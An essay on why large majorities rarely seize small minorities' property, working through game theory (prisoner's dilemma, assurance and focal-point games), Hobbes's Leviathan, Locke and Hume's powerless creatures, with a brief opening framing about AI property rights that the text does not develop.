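# Why majorities rarely expropriate small minorities: accounts from Hobbes, game theory and the debate about AI

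## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Expropriation means taking a group's property without consent or compensation. A large majority can often do this to a small minority at little risk to itself, through the legislature if it controls one or otherwise by force, but in most places and most years it doesn't. Philosophers have tried to explain this restraint since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and economists and political scientists later joined them. Since 2009 a few writers have also asked whether the same reasons would restrain AI systems far more capable than people.

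Imagine a community of 100 people in which 98 want what the other 2 own. The 98 win any vote, and in a fight they outnumber the 2 by 49 to 1. Why do the 2 keep their property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The law forbids it, but 49 states are more than enough to amend the Constitution, and Alaska could not win a civil war. So neither the letter of the law nor Alaska's own strength explains the restraint. Assadi thinks it is partly that other Americans care about Alaskans. His main explanation, which is contested, is that a seizure on this scale would destroy everyone's trust in property, including the trust of those who did the seizing.

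The stronger group is the one that would win an open fight, and it may be the smaller one, as when a few Mongols ruled enormous conquered populations. The 98 and the 2 are a convenient case because the 98 have both more votes and more force.

### The size of the prize

A very small minority is easy to rob, but if each of the 100 people owns the same amount, the robbers gain little. If 98 take everything from 2 and share it equally, each taker gains about 2 percent of what he already had (2/98), and gains it only once. If 51 take everything from 49, each gains about 96 percent (49/51).

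But the takers' gain depends on how much the victims own, however many victims there are. If the victims own a share *s* of the community's total wealth, taking it all increases the takers' combined wealth by the fraction *s*/(1 − *s*). The takers end up poorer than they began if the fighting, the flight of capital and the work left undone destroy more than a share *s* of the total.

| Takers | Victims | Victims' share of wealth | Gain to the takers | Loss of total wealth that cancels the gain |
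|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 51 | 49 | 49% | 96% | 49% |
| 98 | 2 | 30% | 43% | 30% |

So part of the puzzle may be less deep than it looks. The 98 would gain little by robbing 2 people of average means, so even a small downside is enough to deter them. In Alaska's case, each person in the other 49 states would get about $3,000. But if the robbery had no downside at all, even a small gain would favor going ahead. The other explanations therefore still have to identify a downside, though it can be small unless the minority is as rich as the one in the last row.

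But the 98 need not all share the proceeds. If 4 of them do the robbing and keep what they take, each of the 4 gains 50 percent, even when the victims are no richer than anyone else. A small band is therefore strongly tempted, and much then depends on whether the other 94 join in, ignore it or stop it. Assadi's account of the Cherokee, a people of the American South-East who held their land under treaties with the federal government, fits this pattern. White settlers were invading the land, and he lists the government's lack of police to keep them out among the reasons President Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties.

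### Taxation, partial taking, total expropriation and killing

Arguments about majorities and minorities often slide between four quite different outcomes.

Taxation charges an owner under a general rule, usually year after year, and leaves him in control of his property. Partial taking removes some of the property itself, and total expropriation removes all of it. Killing the owner also eliminates whatever he would have produced later.

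The border between taxation and partial taking is disputed. In June 2026 the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) attacked a proposal by Bernie Sanders for the government to acquire half of the stock of the companies concerned, which Sanders described as a "one-time 50 percent tax". The blog argued that calling it a tax makes no difference, because control over use is a central part of ownership and the proposal was designed to transfer control. It also cited a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when a cable box occupied a small part of a roof. On this view, whether a measure is a taking depends on what the government ends up controlling, not on the percentage it acquires.

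Conquerors can have a selfish reason to spare the people they conquer, because living people can be taxed every year. Assadi gave an example to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2026) in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He said that after conquering China, the Mongols meant to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that it would be better to let the Chinese carry on working and tax them.

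The distinction matters because a reason against one outcome may not be a reason against another. In Assadi's example, Thomas Jefferson, president before Jackson, wanted the Indian nations to take up modern farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi told Filan that the plan was economically rational, but added that he was not calling it just. A theory that predicts "no total expropriation" can therefore be correct even if the weaker group loses most of what it has.

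In modern democracies, majorities usually tax the rich rather than expropriate them, and they tax them less than people once expected. According to Shapiro's *Why the poor don't soak the rich* (2002), nineteenth-century conservatives and socialists agreed that under universal suffrage most voters would be poor, and would tax the rich and transfer the proceeds to themselves. Shapiro finds no systematic relationship between democracy and downward redistribution. In the United States, inequality rose sharply between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the lowering of the voting age in 1971 had widened the electorate. Research by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and two co-authors, summarised in The Economist's *As inequality grows, so does the political influence of the rich*, finds that democracies do raise more tax than other regimes, but that this does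 not reliably reduce inequality. Economists have an established literature on the question, which includes Roemer's *Why the Poor Do not Expropriate the Rich in Democracies* (1995).

Some of the restraint may come from voters' beliefs. The politics site Good Authority reports that some poor voters think capitalism is fair and the rich deserve respect for their achievements, while others expect to be rich one day. Only the first is a moral reason, since the second is long-term self-interest and would disappear if nobody could hope to join the minority.

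### What "rarely" means

"Rarely" here means that attacks are few compared with the occasions on which a stronger group could have attacked. Most of those occasions are not in history books because nothing happened. The claim is compatible with terrible exceptions. Jackson's government stripped the Cherokee of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. In nineteenth-century Tasmania, British settlers killed much of the Aboriginal population and the colony removed the survivors to a penal settlement.

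A low yearly rate can also be a poor comfort to those who live under it. If a minority faced a 1 percent chance of attack each year, independently of the year before, it would have about a 63 percent chance of suffering at least one attack in a century. (The 1 percent is an invented figure, chosen to show how small risks add up.)

### Ideas from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The explanations of why majorities rarely expropriate small minorities rely mostly on six of its ideas.

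An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, because a driver who switches sides alone risks a crash.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the standard example, in which two prisoners get two years each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who confesses therefore serves no years instead of two if his partner stays silent, and five instead of ten if his partner confesses. So both confess and serve five years instead of two. Promising each other beforehand to stay silent does not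 help, because nothing makes either of them keep the promise.

A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player wants to do what they expect the others to do. In the encyclopedia's example, two players each choose between two options. They receive 10 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. The worse one is an equilibrium because a player who expects the other to pick the second option does best by picking it too.

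If robbing a neighbour is like confessing in the prisoner's dilemma, only a further reward or penalty will stop it. But if respecting property is more like driving on the left, expectations alone can sustain it, though different expectations could sustain something much worse.

A focal point is the equilibrium that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. For example, two strangers who want the last free seat may both assume that whoever reached it first will sit down. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in 1960, and *Focal Coordination and Language in Human Evolution* (Myerson 2024) uses them to explain ownership. In its model, two individuals meet beside something worth 2 to whoever gets it. Each can claim it or defer. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 3. Anyone who defers gets 0.

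| | 2 defers | 2 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 defers | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 1 claims | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

In one equilibrium the first individual claims and the second defers, which amounts to the first owning the thing. In another the roles are reversed. In a third, each claims with probability 2/5. A claim then brings 2 with probability 3/5 and −3 with probability 2/5, which averages to zero because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from the prize. Both individuals therefore have a use for any shared cue that settles who defers, such as prior possession or rank.

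An equilibrium can therefore be stable and still be unjust. A rule that the low-ranking always give way prevents fights just as well as a rule of first possession. Explaining why people respect a social order does not justify it, and a minority's safety does not prove that it acquired its wealth fairly. Still, Myerson argued in an earlier paper that justice can guide even selfish people when they treat it as the criterion for choosing among equilibria. The rules people settle on vary a good deal. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expect a skilled hunter to hand over his kill and respond to refusal with ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder.

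Myerson's game also shows why the case of the 98 and the 2 is hard. In it, a fight hurts both players. Suppose instead that one player would win easily and come out 1 ahead even if the other resisted. That player now does better by claiming the thing no matter what the other does, so the equilibrium in which the weaker player owns it disappears. Whatever protects the 2 must therefore come from outside a simple contest with a united 98: from third parties, later rounds, divisions among the 98, or what the 98 care about.

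The more patient a player is, the more they value later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff of 1 next period is worth today. A levy of 10 a year, starting next year and never ending, is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 90 if δ is 0.9 but only 10 if δ is 0.5. A ruler who could seize 50 today, but would lose the levy by doing so, would leave the taxpayers alone if δ were 0.9 and rob them if it were 0.5.

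A commitment problem arises when a promise fails because its maker will later have both the power and the motive to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example drawn from Hobbes's reasoning. You help me build my house in return for my promise to help with yours, but once mine is finished, I have nothing more to gain by keeping my word. If you foresee this, you won't help me, and we both lose. An outsider can make the bargain work by punishing broken promises severely enough. A stronger group faces the same problem when it offers a weaker one safety in exchange for its work or weapons, and it may be hard to find an outsider who can enforce that promise.

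### The candidate explanations

Writers on the question have proposed seven main reasons for restraint, and several of them can hold at once.

- Mutual vulnerability gives everyone a motive for peace, because even a weak person can kill a strong one by stealth or with the help of friends.
- A common enforcer, usually a state, can punish robbery heavily enough that it does not pay.
- Majorities are unstable, since the intended victims can offer some of the robbers a better deal and so break up the coalition, the set of people acting together against those outside it.
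- Future gains from trade with a minority, or from taxing it, may be worth more than a single haul.
- Third parties may defend a minority by punishing whoever attacks it, though they are not the victims themselves.
- Fear of being next restrains members of the majority who expect that a group which has robbed one minority will go on to pick another from among them.
- Moral concern leads people to leave others' property alone even when they would profit from taking it.

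## 1651: Hobbes on equality, alliances and the sovereign

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of a decade of civil war in England. He wanted to show why people who care above all about staying alive should accept a government with unlimited power. His argument, which was not specifically about minorities, contains the first two candidate explanations, mutual vulnerability and a common enforcer. He thought people needed a common enforcer because mutual vulnerability protects them so badly.

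### Equality and the causes of quarrel

In *Leviathan, Chaps 13-14*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argues that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. So nobody's advantage is large enough to make the rest give up their claims.

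Hobbes argues that because people have similar abilities, they have similar hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. In his account, alliances threaten property as well as protect it. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to join forces and take it from him, perhaps along with his life or liberty. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others.

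Fear alone can also start a fight. A person who cannot trust his neighbours has no better protection than to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody is strong enough to endanger him. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, and because of them, those who would happily have stayed within modest limits cannot survive for long by defence alone.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. By "war" he means a known readiness to fight, with or without actual fighting. Part of his evidence is that his readers lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, although they have laws and armed officers to protect them. He doubts that the whole world was ever in this condition at once, but he sees it in civil wars and in kings who keep their guns pointed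 at each other across the frontier. Without a common power, he argues, there is no property, and a person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it.

On this account, the power to hurt both protects a minority and endangers it. If the 2 can kill a few of the 98, robbing them is less profitable. But the same power gives the 98 a reason to attack out of fear, which they would not have if the 2 were harmless. The 2 would be safest if they could make robbery dangerous while plainly posing no threat to anyone who left them alone, but people who trust nobody are hard to convince of that.

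### The laws of nature and the sovereign

In chapter 14, Hobbes argues that without a government, each person has a right to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive, including a right to other people's bodies. Nobody can live safely while everyone keeps this right, so people have reason to follow certain rules, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up the right to everything, provided others do so too, and to keep only as much liberty against others as you would allow them against you. The condition matters because anyone who gave up the right alone would make himself prey to others.

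In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition, Hobbes adds a third law, that people keep their covenants, or binding agreements. Several later laws would protect a minority. Under one, nobody making peace may reserve a right that he would not grant to everyone else. Another bars a person from judging a dispute if he gains more from one side's victory than the other's. A majority that obeyed these rules could not vote itself the property of the 2.

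Hobbes does not expect people to obey the laws of nature unprompted. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he observes that where people lived in small families, robbery was a trade, and larger spoils brought greater honour. The robbers followed a code of refraining from cruelty and leaving their victims their lives and farming tools. They took only part of what their victims had, which left something to steal next time.

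Hobbes then considers some less drastic remedies than a sovereign. A small band gives little security, because a few extra fighters on either side can decide the battle, and this encourages attack. The number needed depends on the enemy, because a group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not so obvious that it tempts him to attack. At 98 against 2, the advantage is obvious. The 2 need allies far more than weapons, because if 40 of the 98 changed sides, the fight would be 58 against 42, and the 58 might well hesitate to attack.

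Large numbers alone do not solve the problem either, since a crowd in which everyone follows his own judgement can lose to a few who agree. An alliance formed for one war breaks up once the common enemy is gone. Hobbes concludes that people need a permanent power over them all. Each person agrees with every other to hand over the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign makes no promise to them, so it cannot break the agreement. It decides who owns what, judges disputes and punishes offenders. The punishment must outweigh what a person expects to gain by breaking his word.

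So a minority's safety depends first on its power to hurt and to find allies, and then on an enforcer stronger than any faction. If 98 subjects tried to rob the other 2, they would face the sovereign's army. In chapter 30, Hobbes says the sovereign must protect poor and obscure people against the great as readily as it protects the great against them. His reason is partly practical. If powerful people can do violence without punishment, they become insolent, others come to hate them, and that hatred can bring down the state.

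### The Foole

In chapter 15, Hobbes also presents an opponent he calls the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that everyone is responsible for his own survival and contentment, so it is reasonable for him to break an agreement whenever he benefits from doing so, especially if he gains so much that he no longer has to fear anyone. This is close to Hobbes's own starting point, and according to *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, the line between the two men's views "is very fine indeed".

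Hobbes agrees that nobody has to keep a promise when neither side has any assurance that the other will do his part. The dispute is over whether it can be reasonable to break an agreement when the other party has already done his share, or when some power can enforce it. Suppose ten people take turns guarding one another's fields at night, and the tenth is protected for nine nights, then slips away when his turn comes. The question is whether he acted reasonably if he got away with it.

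Hobbes denies it on two grounds. First, we should judge a choice by what the chooser could foresee, so a reckless act is still reckless even if it happens to turn out well. Second, in a state of war nobody can hope to defend himself without confederates. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him cannot expect any alliance to admit or keep him unless its members misjudge him. He may survive because they do, but he could not have counted on it.

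Hobbes's reply depends on how likely the others are to find out and how much the cheater would lose by being expelled. If cheating gains him 10 and expulsion loses him 100, cheating leaves him worse off on average once the chance of expulsion is above 10 percent. A man who could be nearly certain of secrecy would still expect to gain by cheating. Hobbes answers that nobody can be that certain in a world of constant danger, with his life at stake.

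An open robbery by a majority raises a different difficulty, because there is no secret to discover. Suppose the 98 have agreed to defend one another, and then rob 2 people who never belonged to the alliance. They have broken no covenant, so by Hobbes's definition they have committed no injustice. They have also given one another little reason for distrust, and may even trust each other more if they divide the spoils as agreed. The 98 do not need the 2 as allies, so the 2 cannot punish them by refusing to join them. The robber families Hobbes describes fit this pattern, since robbing outsiders brought them honour.

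The reply has more force if the 2 were members of the alliance. Some writers of Hobbes's day held that people need not keep faith with heretics. Hobbes rejects this exception because a fault serious enough to release us from an agreement with a man should have stopped us from making it. A majority that expels and robs 2 of its own allies has therefore shown everyone, including its own members, that it breaks covenants. Whether this deters the 98 depends on whether each of them can imagine being among the next victims. Hobbes comes close to this thought when he warns that a rebel who seizes a crown teaches others to seize it from him in the same way. But he does not apply it to majorities, and the 98 may feel sure that the reason for singling out the 2 will never apply to them.

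### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or fear?

Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to state Hobbes's argument as a game. They disagree about whether people in the state of nature, where there is no government, want to attack peaceful neighbours or only fear that their neighbours will attack them. *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* (2013), a Pomona College seminar handout, presents the first possibility as a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses between starting a war and waiting. Each player's best outcome is to attack while the other waits, and the second best is for both to wait. In an assurance game, a kind of coordination game, the order of these two outcomes is reversed. The table gives one player's payoffs in both games, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst; the other player's are the mirror image.

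| You | The other | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Waits | 3 | 4 |
| Attack | Waits | 4 | 3 |
| Attack | Attacks | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

David Gauthier took the first view in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) recounts how he compared the state of nature to the problem of disarmament between nations. Attacking brings each player 1 more than waiting, whatever the other does, so everyone attacks and gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if everyone waited. Knowing that your neighbour is rational does not help, since a rational neighbour attacks too. A sovereign can solve the problem by punishing attackers. Any penalty greater than 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other player does, but the sovereign has to stay in place, because without the penalty attacking becomes the better choice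 again.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton replied in the 1980s that neighbours meet more than once. In a repeated game, an attack can bring retaliation later, so sufficiently patient players may keep the peace without a sovereign. That creates a problem for Hobbes, who thought a sovereign indispensable. Hampton answered that a sovereign is needed because some people are short-sighted and either don't notice that they are in a repeated game or care too little about later rounds. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes has sensible people attacking out of fear, so war should not depend on short-sightedness. They add that an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma has so many equilibria, some peaceful and some violent, that it predicts neither peace nor war.

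Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, defends the assurance game, shown in the table's last column. He relies on the distinction between Hobbes's second law of nature, which requires people to lay down their rights if others will, and the third, which requires them to keep their agreements. In his view, people in the state of nature all want peace and lack only the assurance that others will keep it. He argues that cheating becomes a problem once they have set up a society, and that the sovereign must then always punish the Foole, even by exclusion or death.

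The payoffs determine how much assurance people need. If the chance that the other player attacks is *p*, waiting brings 4 − 3*p* on average and attacking brings 3 − *p*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below one half. But being caught unprepared may mean death. If it is worth −10 instead of 1, waiting brings 4 − 14*p* and is better only if *p* is below 1/13, or about 8 percent. A peaceful person who thinks that one neighbour in ten is dangerous will then attack first, which gives his neighbours another reason to fear him.

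The sovereign therefore has an easier task in an assurance game. It only has to convince people that attacks are unlikely, because once everyone believes this, nobody wants to attack. Schaefer and Sohn argue that, for the same reason, the game cannot prove that Hobbes was right about war. Peace is already one of its equilibria, and people who all want peace could talk to one another, or one side could make the first friendly move. The game also leaves out people who enjoy conquest, whom Hobbes includes.

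Later models emphasise fear by making people uncertain about whom they are facing. Hun Chung's model (2015) has modest people, who prefer peace, and dominators, who prefer to conquer, and nobody can tell them apart. War is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people put an extremely high value on their own lives. Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) simulated a population whose members learn from experience, and found that even a tiny proportion of dominators eventually leads the modest ones to attack first. Without any dominators, his population does not end up at war.

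Schaefer and Sohn want a model that produces war even then, because Hobbes derives war from competition and distrust before he mentions anyone who loves conquest. Their own model includes a version of his third cause, glory. In it, people care to varying degrees about how much they have compared with others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. This uncertainty erodes trust until everyone is at war. On this reading, vainglory extends beyond a few aggressive men. Hobbes does write that everyone wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and will harm them to get that esteem.

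This mixed reading fits the text best. Hobbes writes of some people who would gladly live within modest bounds, so not everyone has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, and of others who would not, so the situation is not a pure assurance game. For minorities, the differences between these models matter less than the assumption they all share, that the players are equals and each has a good deal to lose if the other strikes first. A majority of 98 has little to fear from a minority of 2, so if it attacks, it will mostly be for gain or glory. Reassurance does not remove those motives, so the 2 need a sovereign that can punish the 98.

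### Locke's objection

John Locke thought that such a sovereign would be the greater danger. In his second *Treatise of Government* (1689), he ridiculed the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He also argued that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to that of 100,000 separate men. Unlike the commander's men, the separate men would first have to agree on a victim and organise an attack.

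Hobbes had died ten years earlier, but he had already answered this kind of complaint in *Leviathan*. He admits that subjects may suffer from the passions of a ruler with unlimited power, but claims that the worst any government does to the people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also argues that rulers have little reason to ruin their subjects, because a sovereign's strength consists in theirs. And he thinks limiting the sovereign achieves nothing, because whoever is strong enough to do so is the real sovereign, and people then have the same complaint about him.

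The comparison with civil war is persuasive for an average subject, but much less so for someone the sovereign has singled out. "The people in general" may be better off under a tyrant than in anarchy while 2 of them lose everything. The sovereign's self-interest gives those 2 little protection. A king would ruin himself by ruining all 100 of his subjects, but if he ruins only 2, he still has 98 to tax and send to war. When Hobbes rejects limits on the sovereign, he assumes that final power must sit in one place, and he blames the civil war on the belief that this power was divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons. Many countries have since divided it without collapsing, which suggests that several bodies can restrain one another even when none is supreme.

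Locke's remedy was that a government may not take a man's property without his consent. For taxation, however, he counted the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives, as the man's own. His remedy therefore protects a people from its king but does little for a minority, such as the 2, whose fellow citizens control the legislature.

### When the majority controls the sovereign

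Hobbes sees this danger and mostly uses it as an argument for monarchy. He concedes that a king may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience. He replies that an assembly can do the same, and has more favourites with more relatives to provide for. He says its members flatter one another and take turns serving each other's greed.

Hobbes's theory gives the victims very little to appeal to. Once the majority has chosen a sovereign, those who voted against it must accept the choice, or the rest may justly destroy them. Everyone counts as an author of whatever the sovereign does, so a man cannot complain of injustice when the sovereign takes his property. He can sue the sovereign under an existing law, as he could a neighbour. But if the sovereign takes his goods by virtue of its power alone, no court can hear the case. In Hobbes's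 state, property is a right against other subjects but not against the sovereign.

Two of Hobbes's ancient examples show what a sovereign majority could do. The people of Athens voted to banish their most powerful fellow citizens for ten years at a time, out of fear of the harm they might do and without asking what crime they had committed. The Romans governed themselves by popular assembly but ruled Judea through an official. Hobbes says that Rome was a monarch to the Judeans, who had no share in that assembly, and he describes the arrangement as the rule "of one people over another people". A permanent minority in a democracy has a vote, unlike the Judeans, but that vote may be worth little if the minority always loses.

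Hobbes does mention some restraints. The law of nature obliges the sovereign to treat people equitably, although the sovereign answers only to God. Public anger can also endanger a ruler, as when the Romans drove out their king Tarquin after one of his sons committed a crime. But such anger restrains a ruler only if other people sympathise with the victim, and here most of those other people are taking part in the robbery. Finally, no one gives up the right to defend his own life, and a subject owes obedience only while the sovereign can protect him. The 2 are therefore entitled to fight back, though they have little chance against 98.

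Hobbes says that nobody is at liberty to resist the sovereign in defence of another man, guilty or innocent, because this would take away the sovereign's means of protecting everyone. The rule makes some sense under a king who keeps 98 subjects from robbing 2. If the 98 are themselves the sovereign, it denies the 2 the allies that made the weak dangerous in chapter 13.

A sovereign's power is also limited in practice because it depends entirely on its subjects' obedience, without which, Hobbes says, a state soon dissolves. A sovereign can overpower 4 robbers because the other 96 people will obey it. If all 98 are determined to rob the 2, a king who wants to stop them has to recruit his soldiers from the robbers. Even a king who isn't controlled by the majority may then have to give way. According to *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame*, deciding whether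 to keep an agreement to obey a sovereign is itself a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

### The premise that carries the weight

Hobbes's argument needs less equality than he claims. In chapter 15 he allows that nature may have made people unequal, but says they must still be treated as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. His argument depends on a person being able to refuse bad terms and on that refusal leaving the others worse off.

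When a group is plainly too weak to defend itself even if it holds together, Hobbes advises each member to save himself by flight or surrender. Surrender alone does not oblige the victor to spare anyone. Until he chooses to trust a captive with physical liberty, the victor has only put off deciding whether to kill him. Hobbes also says that poor people from overcrowded countries may move to thinly populated ones. They must not exterminate the inhabitants, but they may force them to live closer together and farm small plots. Like Jefferson's plan for the Indian nations, this would spare the inhabitants' lives but take most of their land.

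The argument therefore depends on the premise that no party is strong enough to ignore all the others combined. In chapter 31, Hobbes writes that if there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. He would not have needed an agreement with them. Hobbes thinks that only God has such power, and he is surely right about single human beings, since even a tyrant is vulnerable when he sleeps. But he is comparing one person with everybody else, so his point does not cover a group of 98 people who face only 2 others.

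## 1751: Hume on creatures too weak to resist

Hobbes thought there could be no property without a common power, but David Hume thought property could come first. In *Of Morals* (1740), the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes how people could come to leave each other's goods alone without exchanging promises. In 1751 he added that such an arrangement would not cover anyone too weak to resist.

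### Property without a promise

Hume starts from the facts that people are selfish, with a limited generosity that goes mostly to family and friends, and that the goods they want are scarce and easy to carry off. Benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed. He argues that only greed itself can do so, once people notice that they acquire more in a peaceful society than when everyone takes what they can.

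Each person sees that he will benefit from leaving his neighbour's goods alone, provided the neighbour does the same. When both know this, they act on it. Hume calls the result a convention and compares it to two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. He thinks the rule of property develops slowly, like languages and money, as people repeatedly find that breaking it harms them.

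A single act of justice can still harm the public, as in Hume's example of a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a bigot. But Hume argues that the whole system of justice benefits every individual, because society would dissolve without it. Whether it benefits everyone or only most people matters a great deal to a small minority, and Hume says little in the *Treatise* to support the stronger claim.

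In a large society, people hardly notice the damage done by one theft, and they often give in to temptation. Sugden (2019) writes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Hume therefore adds two supports to self-interest. Bystanders sympathise with the victim and blame the thief, and governments enforce the rules. Hume later describes a "sensible knave", similar to Hobbes's Foole, who expects to profit from an occasional injustice without doing much damage to society. Sugden points out that Hume does not contradict the knave.

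The philosopher David Lewis restated Hume's idea in terms of game theory in *Convention* (1969). In Sugden's simplified version, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. These conditions describe an equilibrium. Lewis adds the condition that each person who follows the pattern also wants everyone else to follow it, as a driver who keeps left wants all other drivers to keep left. Sugden uses this condition to explain why conventions come to feel like duties. Someone who had good reason to expect compliance resents a deliberate breach that harms him, and bystanders share his resentment. Sugden thinks Hume had a different extra condition in mind, that everyone prefers the rule to having no rule.

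Suppose each of the 100 people owns 100, and that without any rule, theft and the cost of guarding against it would leave each with 40. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule | Each of the 98 has | Each of the 2 has |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone's property is safe | 100 | 100 |
| Only the property of the 98 is safe | about 102 | 0 |

Each of the 98 gains 60 from having a rule, and about 2 more if the rule leaves out the other 2 people. This narrower rule fails Hume's extra condition for the 2, who would prefer no rule. But it meets the condition among the 98, who can maintain it without the consent of the 2 if the 2 cannot resist. Hume's mechanism therefore explains why people inside a convention respect each other's property, but it does not determine who is included.

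The narrow rule wastes nothing, but that does not help to justify it either. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Basu warns in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* that a society which mercilessly exploits one group may be Pareto optimal, because any relief for the group would leave the exploiters worse off.

### The creatures

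In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a rational species living among human beings, so inferior in body and mind that its members cannot resist us and could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

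Hume's conclusion that justice would not apply to these creatures follows from his view that justice exists because it is useful. He argues earlier that it stops applying when goods are unlimited, and when people are so desperate that following the rules would no longer save them, as after a shipwreck. With the creatures, the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves, because they could take what they wanted without being harmed in return.

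Hume's creatures can work, since they can understand and obey orders. But because they cannot refuse to work, their usefulness does not protect their property. At most it gives their masters a reason to keep them alive, as Yelü Chucai's advice gave the Mongols a reason to spare the Chinese. Their masters could also treat them gently and still take everything they have.

Hume applies the thought to three real cases. He says that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He also writes that the Europeans' great superiority over the colonised peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and that Europeans then threw off justice and even humanity. The word "tempted" suggests that he thought they were wrong, though Sugden observes that he never explains why their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Hume could answer that these peoples were able to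 resist, and often did, so they did not fit his description. But being able to resist would not have saved them, because a convention depends on what people believe, and settlers who wrongly think a people harmless will treat it as harmless.

Hume's third case is women. He says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery and barred them from owning property, and that men, if united, would be strong enough to keep doing this in any country. But women, he says, can commonly "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion, and so come to share men's rights. This was too optimistic even about Britain, where the law then gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. Still, Hume had noticed that a weaker group can protect itself without strength by winning over individual members of the stronger one.

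### How much compassion would be enough?

Hume says that only our compassion and kindness would restrain us from abusing the creatures. How well this protects them depends partly on how many people share the loot. If 98 robbers divide it equally, each gets 1/98 of what the victims lose. A robber then gains nothing on balance if he minds the victims' loss just over 1 percent as much as he would mind losing the same amount himself. If 4 robbers divide it, each has to mind the loss 25 percent as much. Faint compassion could therefore stop a majority from voting to rob a minority but do little to stop a small gang.

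But this assumes that the robber is indifferent to the other robbers. If he cares about their gains as much as the victims' losses, the two feelings almost cancel, and his own share tips him towards robbery. Hume says that people care most about themselves, next about relatives and acquaintances, and least about strangers. If the 2 are strangers to the 98, kindness may even count in favour of robbing them.

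Compassion can also backfire when only some of the strong feel it. Basu describes two well-off producers whose choices affect a poor bystander with no say in them. When both are selfish, the first runs brick kilns and the second runs a dairy. Each earns 101 and the bystander gets 4. Then the first begins to value the bystander's income as much as his own, so he switches to farming, which would give the bystander 8 if the second kept the dairy. But the second can then earn 101 from coal mining and only 100 from dairy, so he moves to coal, and the bystander ends up with 2.

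### Glaucon and the Melians

The idea behind Hume's creatures appears much earlier, in book 2 of Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon sets out a popular account of justice because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. On this account, it is good to wrong others and bad to be wronged, but the harm of being wronged outweighs the benefit of wronging others. People who cannot do wrong without also suffering it therefore agree not to wrong each other. Justice is a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong without punishment, and the worst, being wronged without the power to retaliate. A man strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to accept the agreement.

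Glaucon supports this with the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and seize the throne. The ring protects him from punishment by hiding him. The humans in Hume's example don't need to hide, because their victims are too weak to resist even when they can see who is robbing them.

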